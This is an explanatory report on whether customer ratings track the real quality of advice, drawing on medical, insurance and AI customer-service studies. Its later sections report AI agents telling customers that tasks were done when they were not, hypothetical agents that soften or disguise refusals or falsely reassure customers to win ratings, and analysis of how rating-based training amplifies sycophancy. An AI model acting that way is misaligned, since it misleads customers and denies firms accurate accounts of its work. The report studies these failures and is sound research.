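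### The case for listening to patients

The best-known evidence on the other side is *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience*, by Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013). They reviewed 55 studies from hospitals and primary care and found positive links between patient experience and quality of care more often than no link. Patients with better experiences tended to be in better health, take their medicines as advised and use screening services. Trinh and colleagues report that 77% of the 55 studies found a positive association, 22% found none and under 1% found a negative one. But 1% of 55 is less than one study, so the percentages probably count individual associations.

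A good experience could itself improve care. Patients who trust their doctor are more likely to take their tablets, return for follow-up appointments and mention embarrassing symptoms. If so, a high rating is evidence of trust that improves care, even if the patient knows nothing about medicine.

A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers 30 studies published between 2000 and 2023, all from hospitals or other specialist care. Seven found consistent positive links between experience and safety, six found none and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients with worse experiences received safer care. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The researchers work for a charity that runs patient surveys and so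 has an interest in showing that surveys are useful, but they reported the weak results plainly.

Some of the agreement between ratings and safety comes from harm that patients could see for themselves. In one study in the review, patients who had suffered at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. In another, wards with fewer falls had more satisfied patients. A patient who falls out of bed or gets an infection after surgery doesn't need medical training to know that something went wrong, but may have no idea that a scan was unnecessary.

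This helps to reconcile the two sides. Patients can give lower ratings for harm they notice but not for harm they miss, and they may even give higher ratings when the harm comes from a prescription they wanted. Trinh and colleagues say that surgical patients cannot assess technical matters such as the choice of anaesthetic, so they judge by how well the staff communicate. Similarly, customers in ASIC's study of retirement advice relied on rapport because they could not assess the plan.

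### Asking what happened

Patient surveys can measure experience, meaning what happened (did the doctor explain the treatment options?), or satisfaction, meaning how patients judge their care (how good was it?). *A move toward patient dissatisfaction?* (Pedersen, Vaag and colleagues, 2026) explains that satisfaction ratings depend heavily on expectations. Two patients can receive identical care and rate it differently because one expected more.

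A doctor's charm should affect answers to experience questions less than answers to satisfaction questions. A patient can like a doctor and still report truthfully that nobody mentioned side effects. But Pedersen and colleagues note that most experience questionnaires contain both kinds of question, and that researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. "Did the doctor explain things in a way that was easy to understand?" sounds like a factual question, but a patient can truthfully answer yes about a clear and confident explanation that was wrong.

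Measures of patient satisfaction are also poorly standardised. *Elements of patient satisfaction* (Goodrich and Lazenby, 2022) reviewed 30 studies that used 22 different instruments between them. Only five of the studies defined patient satisfaction, and none of the definitions was new.

The 2026 safety review offers some support for asking specific questions. Of the 16 studies that used only an overall measure of satisfaction, six found no link with safety. All 14 studies that asked about a particular part of care, such as communication, found at least one. But most of those 14 had mixed results, and a study that asks more questions has more chances to find a link. Five of the seven studies with consistently positive results used only an overall measure, so the review doesn't show that overall questions are useless.

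The wording of the questions also cannot explain the high death rate among patients in Fenton's study. Although the paper's title refers to satisfaction, four of its five questions were about experience. A later study used almost the same questions but reached a much more reassuring conclusion because it compared doctors rather than patients.

### Comparing patients or comparing doctors

*Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) examines whether doctors whose patients receive more low-value care get better ratings. Low-value care means services with no expected clinical benefit, such as a brain scan for an uncomplicated headache.

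Comparing patients can give the wrong answer to this question. Suppose two doctors each have 50 keen patients, who visit often and rate their care 9.5 out of 10, and 50 reluctant patients, who rate it 8.5. Scans don't affect these ratings. The first doctor orders needless scans for 20 keen patients and 5 reluctant ones. The second orders them for 40 keen patients and 10 reluctant ones.

Each doctor's average rating is exactly 9.0, so neither would raise it by ordering more scans. But across both practices, the 75 patients who had a scan give an average rating of 9.3, while the 125 who didn't give about 8.8. A researcher comparing patients would therefore conclude that needless scans please people.

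To avoid this problem, Sanghavi and colleagues used two samples of Medicare patients with very little overlap. Insurance claims from the larger sample showed how often each doctor's patients received eight common low-value services, whichever doctor ordered them. Survey answers from the much smaller sample showed how patients rated the same doctors. The claims covered the patients of 100,743 doctors and other primary care professionals, with about 258 patients each. The researchers then sorted the doctors into ten equal groups, from least to most low-value care.

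Patients in the group with the least low-value care rated their health care 9.16 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.13 in the group with the most. Scores for listening, explaining and showing respect differed almost as little. The exception was waiting times: patients in the group with the most low-value care were more likely to report that appointments ran late, and their score on that question was 0.45 points lower. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that overstretched practices may order a quick test instead of thinking more carefully.

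The study may understate any effect on patients' ratings of their main doctor, because that doctor appeared on the claim for fewer than half of the low-value services. Ratings of health care overall should have been less affected by this problem, and they were flat too. Patients may also choose doctors who suit them. If people who like tests pick doctors who order them, all patients could be satisfied, but a doctor who suddenly stopped ordering tests might still get lower ratings.

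Taken at face value, the flat ratings suggest that doctors don't need to order wasteful tests to keep patients happy, but also that patients don't mark doctors down for waste. Sanghavi and colleagues acknowledge that patients may be unable to judge the value of their care. A hospital that relied on these ratings alone would struggle to tell its most wasteful doctors from its least wasteful.

Timing may explain why telemedicine patients appeared to give higher ratings when they got a prescription, while Medicare patients did not. The Medicare survey covered six months of care, so a single test might have barely affected the ratings. Telemedicine patients at Included Health rated a single visit right after it ended, when they knew whether they had got what they wanted. The survey an AI service agent sends at the end of a chat is more like the telemedicine rating.

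Comparing hospitals or wards introduces further differences. *Patient satisfaction, patients leaving hospital against medical advice and mortality* (Grillo Ruggieri, Berta and colleagues, 2018) covers 405 wards in 24 Italian university hospitals. The researchers used the share of patients who left against medical advice as a sign of dissatisfaction, because they had found that regions with more of these departures also had lower satisfaction scores. Wards where more patients left this way tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.42, which supports the view that unhappy patients are a warning sign.

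But the correlation was 0.27 among surgical wards alone, and only 0.12 among medical wards, where it was not statistically significant. The figure for all wards together was higher than either because it included differences between specialties. Internal medicine and orthopaedic wards treat very different patients, which may affect both deaths and walkouts. The researchers still found a link after adjusting for specialty and for how ill the patients were, mainly on surgical wards.

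A firm choosing between AI agents has an advantage over all these researchers, because in an A/B test neither agent gets more of the sick, keen or easily pleased customers. The firm still needs a separate measure of whether the advice was right.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

An AI model can give the right answer when tested alone and still fail to help the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The University of Oxford calls it the largest user study of its kind (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). The study gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as treating the problem at home or going to hospital. It randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to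 a control group that could use any source.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Bean and colleagues attribute the failure largely to how people and models interact. A patient may leave out an important symptom because it seems irrelevant, or overlook the right suggestion among several others. A test that gives the model a complete description of the case and scores only its answers would miss both problems, even if physicians wrote the scoring criteria.

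All three models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. They could improve the choice of action just by judging urgency better, since the older models got that wrong almost half the time even with the full scenario. Extra medical knowledge could do little to help with naming the condition, because the older models already named it in about 95% of cases. A newer model would instead have to ask better questions and make its main advice harder to miss, and only another trial with real users could show whether it does.

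The trial's main results cover what people concluded and chose to do, so they don't show how ratings would have compared with accuracy. But someone who leaves a friendly chat with the wrong diagnosis has no obvious reason to rate the chat poorly.

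## What do insurance customers learn only when they claim?

An insurance policy is a promise to pay if something goes wrong, so a customer who never claims has little way of telling a good policy from a worthless one. A survey sent after the sale reaches buyers before they have made a claim, and most of them never will. Those who do may learn from a refusal letter that an exclusion applied to them all along. The travel insurer in the earlier example had this problem over a single trip, but with life insurance the gap between sale and claim can be 25 years or more.

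A bad policy also harms people who never claim. If a self-employed person buys unemployment cover that excludes the self-employed, every premium is wasted, even if they never lose their work. They may discover the exclusion only if they lose their work and try to claim.

### Life insurance agents in India

In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) tested what Indian life insurance agents recommend when they earn commission on the sale. Trained auditors posed as buyers, followed memorised scripts and recorded the recommendations right after each visit. The main experiment covered 557 visits to 304 agents.

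The agents mostly sold term and whole life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the holder dies within a set period. Whole life insurance combines cover with savings, so it also pays something to holders who survive. It earned the agents much more commission than term insurance did.

For most buyers, term insurance plus a separate savings account was far better value than a savings-linked policy. In one example, a 35-year-old man wanted 500,000 rupees of cover, then about $10,000. A savings-linked policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a term policy cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates paying 8%, he would have about 1.32 million rupees after 25 years, compared with 878,000 from the savings-linked policy. His family would also receive more if he died at any point during those 25 years.

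A buyer who survived would still get a large payment from the savings-linked policy, and might be delighted with it. Agents encouraged this way of thinking by telling buyers that term premiums would be "lost" or "wasted" if they lived. (So are the premiums on a house that doesn't burn down.)

In about half of the visits, the auditor said he wanted to protect his family at an affordable cost, which called for term insurance. In these visits, only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone, and 74% recommended whole life alone. One agent asked a buyer who wanted term insurance if he was planning to kill himself. Another offered a whole life policy and called it term insurance.

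In the other visits, the auditor said he wanted to save but lacked the discipline, which made whole life a more reasonable choice. The researchers also randomly varied whether the auditor said he had heard that term insurance or whole life was a good product. The table shows how often the agent recommended any term insurance.

| What the buyer needed | Had heard whole life was good | Had heard term was good |
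|---|---|---|
| Help with saving | 2% | 12% |
| Affordable cover | 14% | 25% |

The figure rose by about 12 percentage points when the buyer needed affordable cover, and by about 10 when the buyer had heard a friend speak well of term insurance. Agents usually responded by adding a term policy to a whole life policy, so the customer was paying for both.

When buyers needed help with saving, agents were more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations if the buyer had heard good things about it, even though correcting the mistake would have earned the agent more. Commission alone therefore doesn't explain their advice. Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting customers can lose the sale. The buyer's remark had about as much effect when it contradicted the stated need as when it agreed, which counts against the other explanation, that agents took it as a clue to what the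 buyer really needed.

Insurance agents still put selling whole life ahead of pleasing the customer. Even when the buyer needed term insurance and had heard it was good, agents didn't recommend it in three-quarters of the visits.

The auditors did not rate the agents, so the experiment cannot show how satisfied real buyers would have been. But agreement and a promise of money back are pleasant to hear, and the harm would appear only if the buyer died. Among auditors who needed affordable cover and had heard good things about it, those offered whole life would have paid about 28,000 rupees a year for 522,000 rupees of cover, while those offered term insurance would have paid about 31,000 for 2.3 million, more than four times as much cover.

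Requiring agents to disclose their commissions did not fix their advice. India's insurance regulator introduced this rule in July 2010 for policies that invest the savings in shares. In a separate experiment, agents recommended those policies in 83% of visits before the rule and 56% after it, but they switched to ordinary whole life policies, whose commissions they still did not have to disclose. They recommended term insurance no more often than before. The mix of agents changed between the two periods, but a large drop in recommendations of the share-based policies remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

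An AI agent earns no commission, but it could still learn to recommend more expensive policies if its owner selected versions by sales, and to agree with buyers if its owner selected them by ratings.

### How British customers found out about PPI

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's repayments for a time after redundancy, illness, an accident or death. According to the FCA's *PPI complaints* (2023), UK firms sold most of it between 1990 and 2010, alongside loans, credit cards and mortgages. The FCA estimated in *Freedom of Information* (2018), a reply to a public request, that firms had sold between 52 and 64 million policies.

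Payment protection insurance (PPI) helped some people, but many buyers didn't need it or could not have claimed on it. The Independent reported that it could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan, and that many holders discovered they could not claim because they were self-employed or had a medical condition. Policyholders as a group got back only 14% of their premiums in claims, compared with 54% for home insurance.

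Customers could have learned about the exclusions before buying. When the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, sent mystery shoppers to bank branches, only half reported hearing about the main limitations and exclusions, according to Life Insurance International, a trade publication. Few customers had another policy to compare with theirs. The Competition Commission's *PPI — FINAL REPORT* (2009) found that the vast majority bought payment protection insurance (PPI) at the same time as the credit and that many didn't know they could get it elsewhere.

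Customer satisfaction even served as a defence of payment protection insurance (PPI). In 2007, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then a UK consumer protection body, referred the PPI market for investigation. According to NS Insurance, Angela Knight, who was about to lead the British Bankers' Association, objected that the OFT itself had said consumers were satisfied. Knight was speaking for the banks, but the claim is plausible, because a borrower who had just got a loan and believed the repayments were protected had good reason to feel content.

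A rejected claim was one way for customers to discover a problem with their payment protection insurance (PPI). The Financial Conduct Authority set a deadline of August 2019 for PPI complaints, but made an exception for customers with live policies whose later claims failed because of eligibility rules, exclusions or limitations. Those customers might have had no reason to complain earlier.

Many others needed someone to tell them. *Payment protection insurance complaints* (2017), an FCA policy statement, reports that firms had sent more than 5.5 million letters to customers who were at high risk of having been mis-sold a policy but had not complained. Some people didn't know whether they had PPI, so they were unlikely to leave it a bad review. In the first ten months of an FCA advertising campaign, people made 8.4 million enquiries to check for a policy, according to *Payment protection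 insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* (2018).

By April 2021, firms had repaid over £38.3 billion to PPI customers. Jones (2020) reported in *FCA publishes final PPI complaints report* that customers had made more than 32.4 million complaints, and that firms paid redress in over 80% of cases where the person had held a policy. People with a strong case were probably more likely to complain, so the share of all PPI that was unsuitable may have been lower. Some of the money also compensated customers for large commissions that lenders had hidden from them, whether or not the cover suited them.

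Complaints revealed the problem, but slowly. The UK's National Audit Office warned that complaints are an imperfect guide to current mis-selling because they may concern old sales (Hamblin, 2016, *NAO publishes mis-selling report*). Mis-selling accounted for 25% of customer complaints to financial firms in 2010 and 59% in 2014, although the main years of payment protection insurance sales were over by then. An insurer that relied on complaints to judge an AI sales agent might replace it several times before complaints revealed the first version's mistakes.

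### Few customers appeal a refused claim

Even a customer who claims may not learn whether the policy was good, because an insurer can wrongly refuse a claim and the customer may believe the refusal was correct. Some of the best public figures on refused claims come from US health insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses plans that people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace.

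In 2024, insurers on the marketplace denied about 85 million claims for in-network care, or 19% of those they received. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials to the insurer, roughly one in 323. Insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials that customers appealed.

We can't conclude that a third of all denials were wrong, because customers with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Administrative problems, such as duplicate claims and missing information, made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave for denials, while a lack of medical necessity made up only 5%. Insurers also paid some denied claims later, when the provider filed a new one. But if 1% of the denials were wrong, that would be 850,000 claims, more than three times the number of appeals.

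Many customers don't know whether they can take a dispute beyond their insurer. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among insurers that reported at least ten of these outside appeals in 2024, customers pursued one after only 4% of the first appeals that the insurer rejected.

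Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's scan. Its AI agent apologises, explains the refusal clearly and helps her spread the cost over six months. She assumes her policy doesn't cover the scan and gives the agent 4 out of 5 for being helpful. The insurer's record shows a courteous conversation, a good rating and a request closed without a human employee, and it could have looked the same if the refusal had been correct.

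Appeals would be unlikely to reveal the agent's errors either. If customers appealed wrong refusals only as often as they appeal denials in general, an agent that wrongly refused 100 claims would have about a 27% chance of facing even one appeal. Customers probably appeal wrong refusals more often than that, but the rate would have to be many times higher before an insurer could treat a lack of appeals as evidence of accuracy.

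### When the refusal is right

It is easier to see the error when a customer gives good service a low rating. Suppose a man claims for a flooded kitchen, but his home insurance excludes floods. The agent correctly refuses the claim, quotes the exclusion and tells him how to challenge the decision. He rates the agent 1 out of 5 because he has a ruined kitchen and no money to repair it. His anger may be justified if nobody explained the exclusion when he bought the policy, but then the fault is in how the policy was sold.

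An insurer that ranks its agents by customer rating could therefore keep the worse one. For example, one agent might refuse 100 claims correctly but bluntly and average 2.0 out of 5. Another might refuse 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly, but be sympathetic enough to average 3.5.

Ratings can also distort how an agent delivers bad news. An agent might describe a rejected claim as "under review", or word the refusal so softly that the customer doesn't realise it is final. Paying invalid claims would please customers too, but other policyholders would eventually pay for them.

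Some of the improvement in ratings would be genuine, because customers accept a refusal more easily when someone explains it well. The high ratings of Included Health's telemedicine clinicians suggest this. An insurer should want its agents to explain refusals well, but it has to check separately that the refusals are right.

### Explaining claims and deciding them

It matters whether an AI system talks to customers about their claims or decides the claims. UnitedHealthcare's Avery and Travelers' voice agent talk to customers, while Allianz's automation of spoiled-food claims in Australia is closer to deciding whether to pay.

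A conversational agent can do harm without deciding anything, as the travel insurer's agent did by telling everyone yes. A decision system might never speak to a customer, so nobody rates it directly. Its mistakes affect the scores of whichever agent or employee tells the customer the decision, and good scores for charm could hide those mistakes. An insurer that uses both kinds of system needs to check the explanation and the decision separately against the policy.

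The figures that UnitedHealthcare and Cigna announced for their agents don't connect the agents' answers to the bills that members later received, so outsiders cannot yet check one against the other. In the federal data on denied claims, insurers must report reasons such as a missing referral or an excluded service, but no category records whether software made the decision. The data therefore cannot show whether automation has made denials more or less accurate.

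KFF says AI tools may reduce the administrative errors that lead to improper denials and help patients and doctors appeal, though it warns that federal oversight could be difficult. Easier appeals would help customers and give insurers a better record of their own mistakes. But an insurer's own agent may have to tell customers they can appeal, and each appeal that goes to human staff could lower the agent's self-service rate.

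## Do customers notice when an AI agent fails the task?

Researchers found little connection between customers' ratings of an agent and the records of whether it completed the task, even for requests that are easier to check than an insurance policy. A booking record, for example, shows whether an airline moved a passenger to the Tuesday flight. But customers usually rate the agent as the chat closes, when they may have only its word that the change went through.

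### Checking the record

Several of these studies use τ²-bench or its predecessor, τ-bench, which are sets of simulated customer service tasks from Sierra, a company that builds service agents. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks in which one language model plays the customer, following instructions about who they are and what they want, and another is the agent under test. The agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of invented orders or flight reservations. When the conversation ends, a program inspects the database.

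*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule for passing a retail task. The final database must exactly match the one correct outcome, and the agent's replies must include any information the customer was supposed to get. If a customer wants to return a kettle and exchange a lamp, an agent that returns the kettle but forgets the lamp fails, even if it politely says that everything is done. In τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, the customer has to do part of the work, such as switching off airplane mode, and the program checks whether the phone then works.

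The newest version has banking tasks, in which the agent must find the right policy among 698 documents and then, for example, freeze a card and open a dispute. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of them. It completed only 40% even when it was given the exact documents it needed. The best score without that help had risen to 37.4% by May 2026, according to Barres (2026).

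### What satisfied raters missed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study from Amazon, used τ²-bench to test whether satisfaction indicates success. Its main experiment covered 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers, and about 3,700 conversations on retail and airline tasks.

Three people each read a smaller set of 150 conversations and scored their satisfaction from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent was involved or whether it had succeeded. They largely agreed. Bodhwani and colleagues count a combined rating of 5 or more as satisfied, and 40 conversations met that threshold. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%) and in 86 of all 150 (57.3%), so a satisfied rating did not help predict whether the customer had got what they asked for.

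In one conversation, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to a purple polyester v-neck in size S. The agent told him both modifications were complete, but it had left one of the orders unchanged. The panel gave the conversation 5.5.

The panel also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to use the service again. None of these scores correlated more than weakly with success. The agent had failed the task in 63% of the conversations that the panel rated highly for helpfulness.

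The instructions may explain part of this. Bodhwani and colleagues told the raters to judge how it felt to be served, and warned them that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. The raters might have caught more failures if asked to look for them, but a firm that asks customers "were you satisfied?" isn't asking them to look for failures either. The sample of satisfied conversations was also small. A rough 95% confidence interval for their failure rate is 42% to 71%, so satisfaction could still be a weak guide to success.

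### An agent broken on purpose

The panel's 150 conversations appear to come from a second experiment, in which Bodhwani and colleagues ran a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations. They made four of these worse by cutting replies short or ending conversations early, without changing the agent's prompt or tools. The table shows the share of tasks completed, the average panel rating and the average score from an AI judge that could see the agent's actions.

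| Configuration | Tasks completed | AI judge (1–7) | Human panel (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good settings (average of three) | 0.66 | 4.26 | 3.85 |
| Medium settings (average of five) | 0.64 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| Degraded: replies cut at 96 tokens | 0.20 | 2.27 | 2.94 |
| Degraded: replies cut at 72 tokens, chat at 12 steps | 0.02 | 2.38 | 3.12 |
| Degraded: replies cut at 48 tokens, chat at first error | 0.00 | 1.65 | 2.69 |
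| Degraded: chat cut at 6 steps | 0.00 | 2.70 | 4.64 |

Verified success fell from 0.66 with good settings to an average of 0.05 for the degraded agents, but the average panel rating dropped only half a point, from 3.85 to 3.35.

The raters noticed some of the damage. Three of the four degraded agents got the lowest ratings of the 12 agents, probably because a reader can see when a reply breaks off. The fourth wrote normal replies, but its conversations stopped before it completed any tasks. It still averaged 4.64, the second-highest rating. Each average rests on only about a dozen conversations, so the exact order means little, but such a high score is hard to dismiss.

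Of the 1,485 failed conversations in the main experiment, 96.5% ended normally, so a self-service rate would probably count many of them as successes.

### A judge that sees the agent's actions

For the main experiment, Bodhwani and colleagues used AI models as raters. One rater received only the messages a customer would see and estimated how satisfied the customer would be. The other, the informed judge, also received the customer's goal and a record of the agent's tool use. Its instructions ranked policy compliance first, solving the problem second, and manners below both.

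The agents failed in 40.2% of all these conversations. The failure rate was 32.7% among conversations with a high satisfaction estimate and 20.0% among those the informed judge accepted. The satisfaction estimate was therefore of some use in screening out failures here, but the informed judge was much better.

The judge's advantage over the human panel was smaller than these figures suggest, because the panel rated conversations from a group with more failures. On the same 150 conversations, the agent had failed in 47.6% of those the informed judge accepted and 57.5% of those the panel accepted. The judge gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7. Seeing the agent's actions helps, but a judge can still fail to notice that a required action is missing.

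The informed judge was far better at ranking agents than at spotting individual failures, because many of its errors cancel out over a hundred or more conversations. Its ranking of the 25 agents had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by verified success. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time.

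But the judge preferred the worse agent in 31% of closer pairs. This matters because firms usually choose between similar agents, such as this month's version and last month's. Each agent's measured success rate has a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so in a few close pairs the "worse" agent may have been the better one. Averaging four AI judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Refusing to rank agents whose scores were too close roughly halved the error rate, to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs undecided.

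The satisfaction estimate did about as well as the informed judge on close pairs, but it preferred the worse agent in about 10% of the other pairs. For example, one version of Qwen3-32B, a small open-weight model, completed 37% of its tasks and scored 5.60 for satisfaction, while a version of GPT-5.4 completed 77% and scored 5.56. The informed judge gave the Qwen version 2.54 and the GPT version 5.62.

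A firm can therefore learn a lot by pairing customer ratings with a judge that looks for faults. Nubank's satisfaction gains are more convincing because its evaluators also found fewer faults. The results also depend on the choice of judge, since Claude Opus 4.8 rated all agents more favorably than GPT-5.5 did, especially those built on Claude models.

### When people play the customer

The GAUGE raters read conversations they hadn't taken part in and had no money at stake. A real customer knows which orders they wanted to change and has a reason to check. The customers were also simulated, which may have affected the ratings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages when it played a customer, compared with 15% for people given the same tasks. In one GAUGE conversation, the simulated customer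 warmly thanked the agent for an incorrect rebooking, and a rater might reasonably conclude that the customer was satisfied.

Zhou and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems. Its 451 participants played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, talked to an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then judged the result. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed. People who held the conversation themselves were therefore no better at spotting failures than the GAUGE panel, though they too were following a script and had no personal stake in the outcome.

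When the customer and the database check disagree, the customer isn't always wrong. An agent can solve the problem in a way the test's designers didn't foresee and fail the check. It can also pass by correctly refusing a request that breaks the policy, which leaves the customer with nothing. Some of the tests are faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original airline tasks lists known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, in 24 of 50. Sierra has since corrected many tasks. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated customer made mistakes in 40% of the original retail conversations, including critical ones in 12%, so the agent isn't to blame for every failure.

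These faults mislabel some good conversations as failures, which makes ratings look less informative than they are. But the faults can't explain everything, because one of the T-shirt orders really did stay unchanged, and an agent that stops after six steps leaves the work unfinished by any standard.

Ratings could also hide differences between groups of customers. Seshadri and colleagues asked real people to carry out retail tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. It completed 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers did not compare the two groups' satisfaction, but if one group's requests fail more often and its members don't notice at the time, the firm's ratings won't reveal the problem.

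None of these experiments continued long enough for a customer to discover the failure. Someone whose refund never arrives may notice on their next bank statement, and a passenger with the wrong booking will find out by the time they reach the airport. By then they have already rated the chat. This becomes a bigger problem if agents trained on ratings learn to hide their errors.

### Quicker chats, lower ratings

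Ratings can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled certain standard requests, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the experiment were of the kind the AI could take. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker if the request was too difficult for the AI or the customer seemed upset, and workers could also step in on their own.

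The AI shortened the standard chats by about 15%, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of 5. (Wang and colleagues report 16.8% because they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage.) Alibaba counts a problem as unsolved if the customer gets in touch again about the same issue within seven days. These repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though a more detailed analysis by the hour found a significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems, but the change is small compared with the 43% of all chats that lead to a repeat contact.

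The contrast was sharper in the chats that the AI finished alone, about 35% of those it started. Compared with similar chats handled by people, they took about half as long and led to almost exactly as many repeat contacts, but ratings were 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest customers disliked how the AI communicated. The low ratings are more surprising because the comparison probably favors the AI, which finished only the chats that went smoothly enough for nobody to step in.

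A customer who gave up can count as a success in the number of repeat contacts, just as in the self-service rate. Only 17% of chats received a rating, although this share was similar with and without the AI. The system dates from 2024, and customers might prefer a current model's manner.

In some chats the ratings did reflect a real problem. When the algorithm transferred a chat to a worker because the customer was upset, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by people, and repeat contacts were 6 points higher. The workers who took over these chats wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. When the algorithm transferred a chat because the request was too difficult for the AI, both measures were about the same as in chats handled entirely by people.

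A firm that looked only at ratings for the standard chats might have dropped the AI, even though it solved about as many problems in less time. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

### Fair treatment and a fair remedy

Complaints are useful for separating how an agent treats customers from what it does for them, because angry customers care about both. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery companies. An AI judge gave each conversation three scores from 1 to 5, for how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process, and how well the remedy suited the problem.

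Every agent scored higher on the remedy than on process or treatment. GPT-5, one of the two best, averaged 3.9 for the remedy, 3.5 for the process and 3.3 for treatment. This fits the Taobao result, where the AI apparently solved problems about as well as people did but customers liked it less.

The agents often offered compensation before they had found out what went wrong. Customers may accept a quick offer even when it isn't the right response. In the retail complaints, simulated customers accepted a resolution from Qwen3-32B 94% of the time, compared with 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yet Qwen3-32B scored lower on treatment, process and remedy, and it offered 63% more compensation on average. A firm choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked Qwen3-32B.

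When Ng and colleagues gave GPT-5 guidance on complaint-handling procedure, its treatment score rose from 3.2 to 3.9 and its remedy score from 3.8 to 4.1, even though it offered slightly less compensation.

Both the customers and the main judge in this study were AI models, so the scores are estimates of what people would consider fair. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the quality of interactions higher than people did but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. If the judge here, GPT-5, has the same bias, real customers would see an even larger gap between the remedy and how the agent treated them.

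## What does an agent learn when it is trained on ratings?

The agents in the studies of failed tasks did not learn from their scores. When a firm trains an agent on satisfaction ratings, behaviour that customers rate highly becomes more common. Training can therefore turn an occasional fault into the agent's usual behaviour, even if the fault raises ratings only modestly.

### How training multiplies a small advantage

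Training usually aims for the highest predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, it changes the probability of each possible answer as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(βr).

Here r is the rating that the reward model predicts for the answer, and β is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. If all answers of one kind have the same predicted rating, training multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by

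exp(β × its rating advantage).

Suppose that before training, the travel insurer's agent from the earlier example falsely reassures 10% of the customers whose policy excludes their illness, so the odds are 1 to 9. Reassured customers give 4.5 out of 5 and customers who hear the truth give 3.0, so false reassurance has an advantage of 1.5 points. If β is about 1.47, the exponent is 2.2 and the odds rise ninefold to 1 to 1, which means that after training the agent misleads about half of these customers. If β were twice as large, it would mislead about 90%.

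The result also depends on how often the agent gave false reassurance before training. An agent that falsely reassured only one such customer in 1,000 would still mislead fewer than 1% of them after the same training.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general version, in which answers of the same kind can have different predicted ratings. Training makes agreement more common if the average of exp(βr) is higher among answers that agree with a mistaken user than among answers that correct the user. The exponential gives extra weight to high predicted ratings, so when β is large, a few very highly rated agreeing answers can make agreement more common even if corrections have a higher average rating.

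A simpler method has a similar effect. The model writes several answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. If 10% of the insurer's draft answers were false reassurance and these always scored highest, the highest-scoring of four drafts would be false reassurance 34% of the time, and the highest-scoring of seven 52% of the time.

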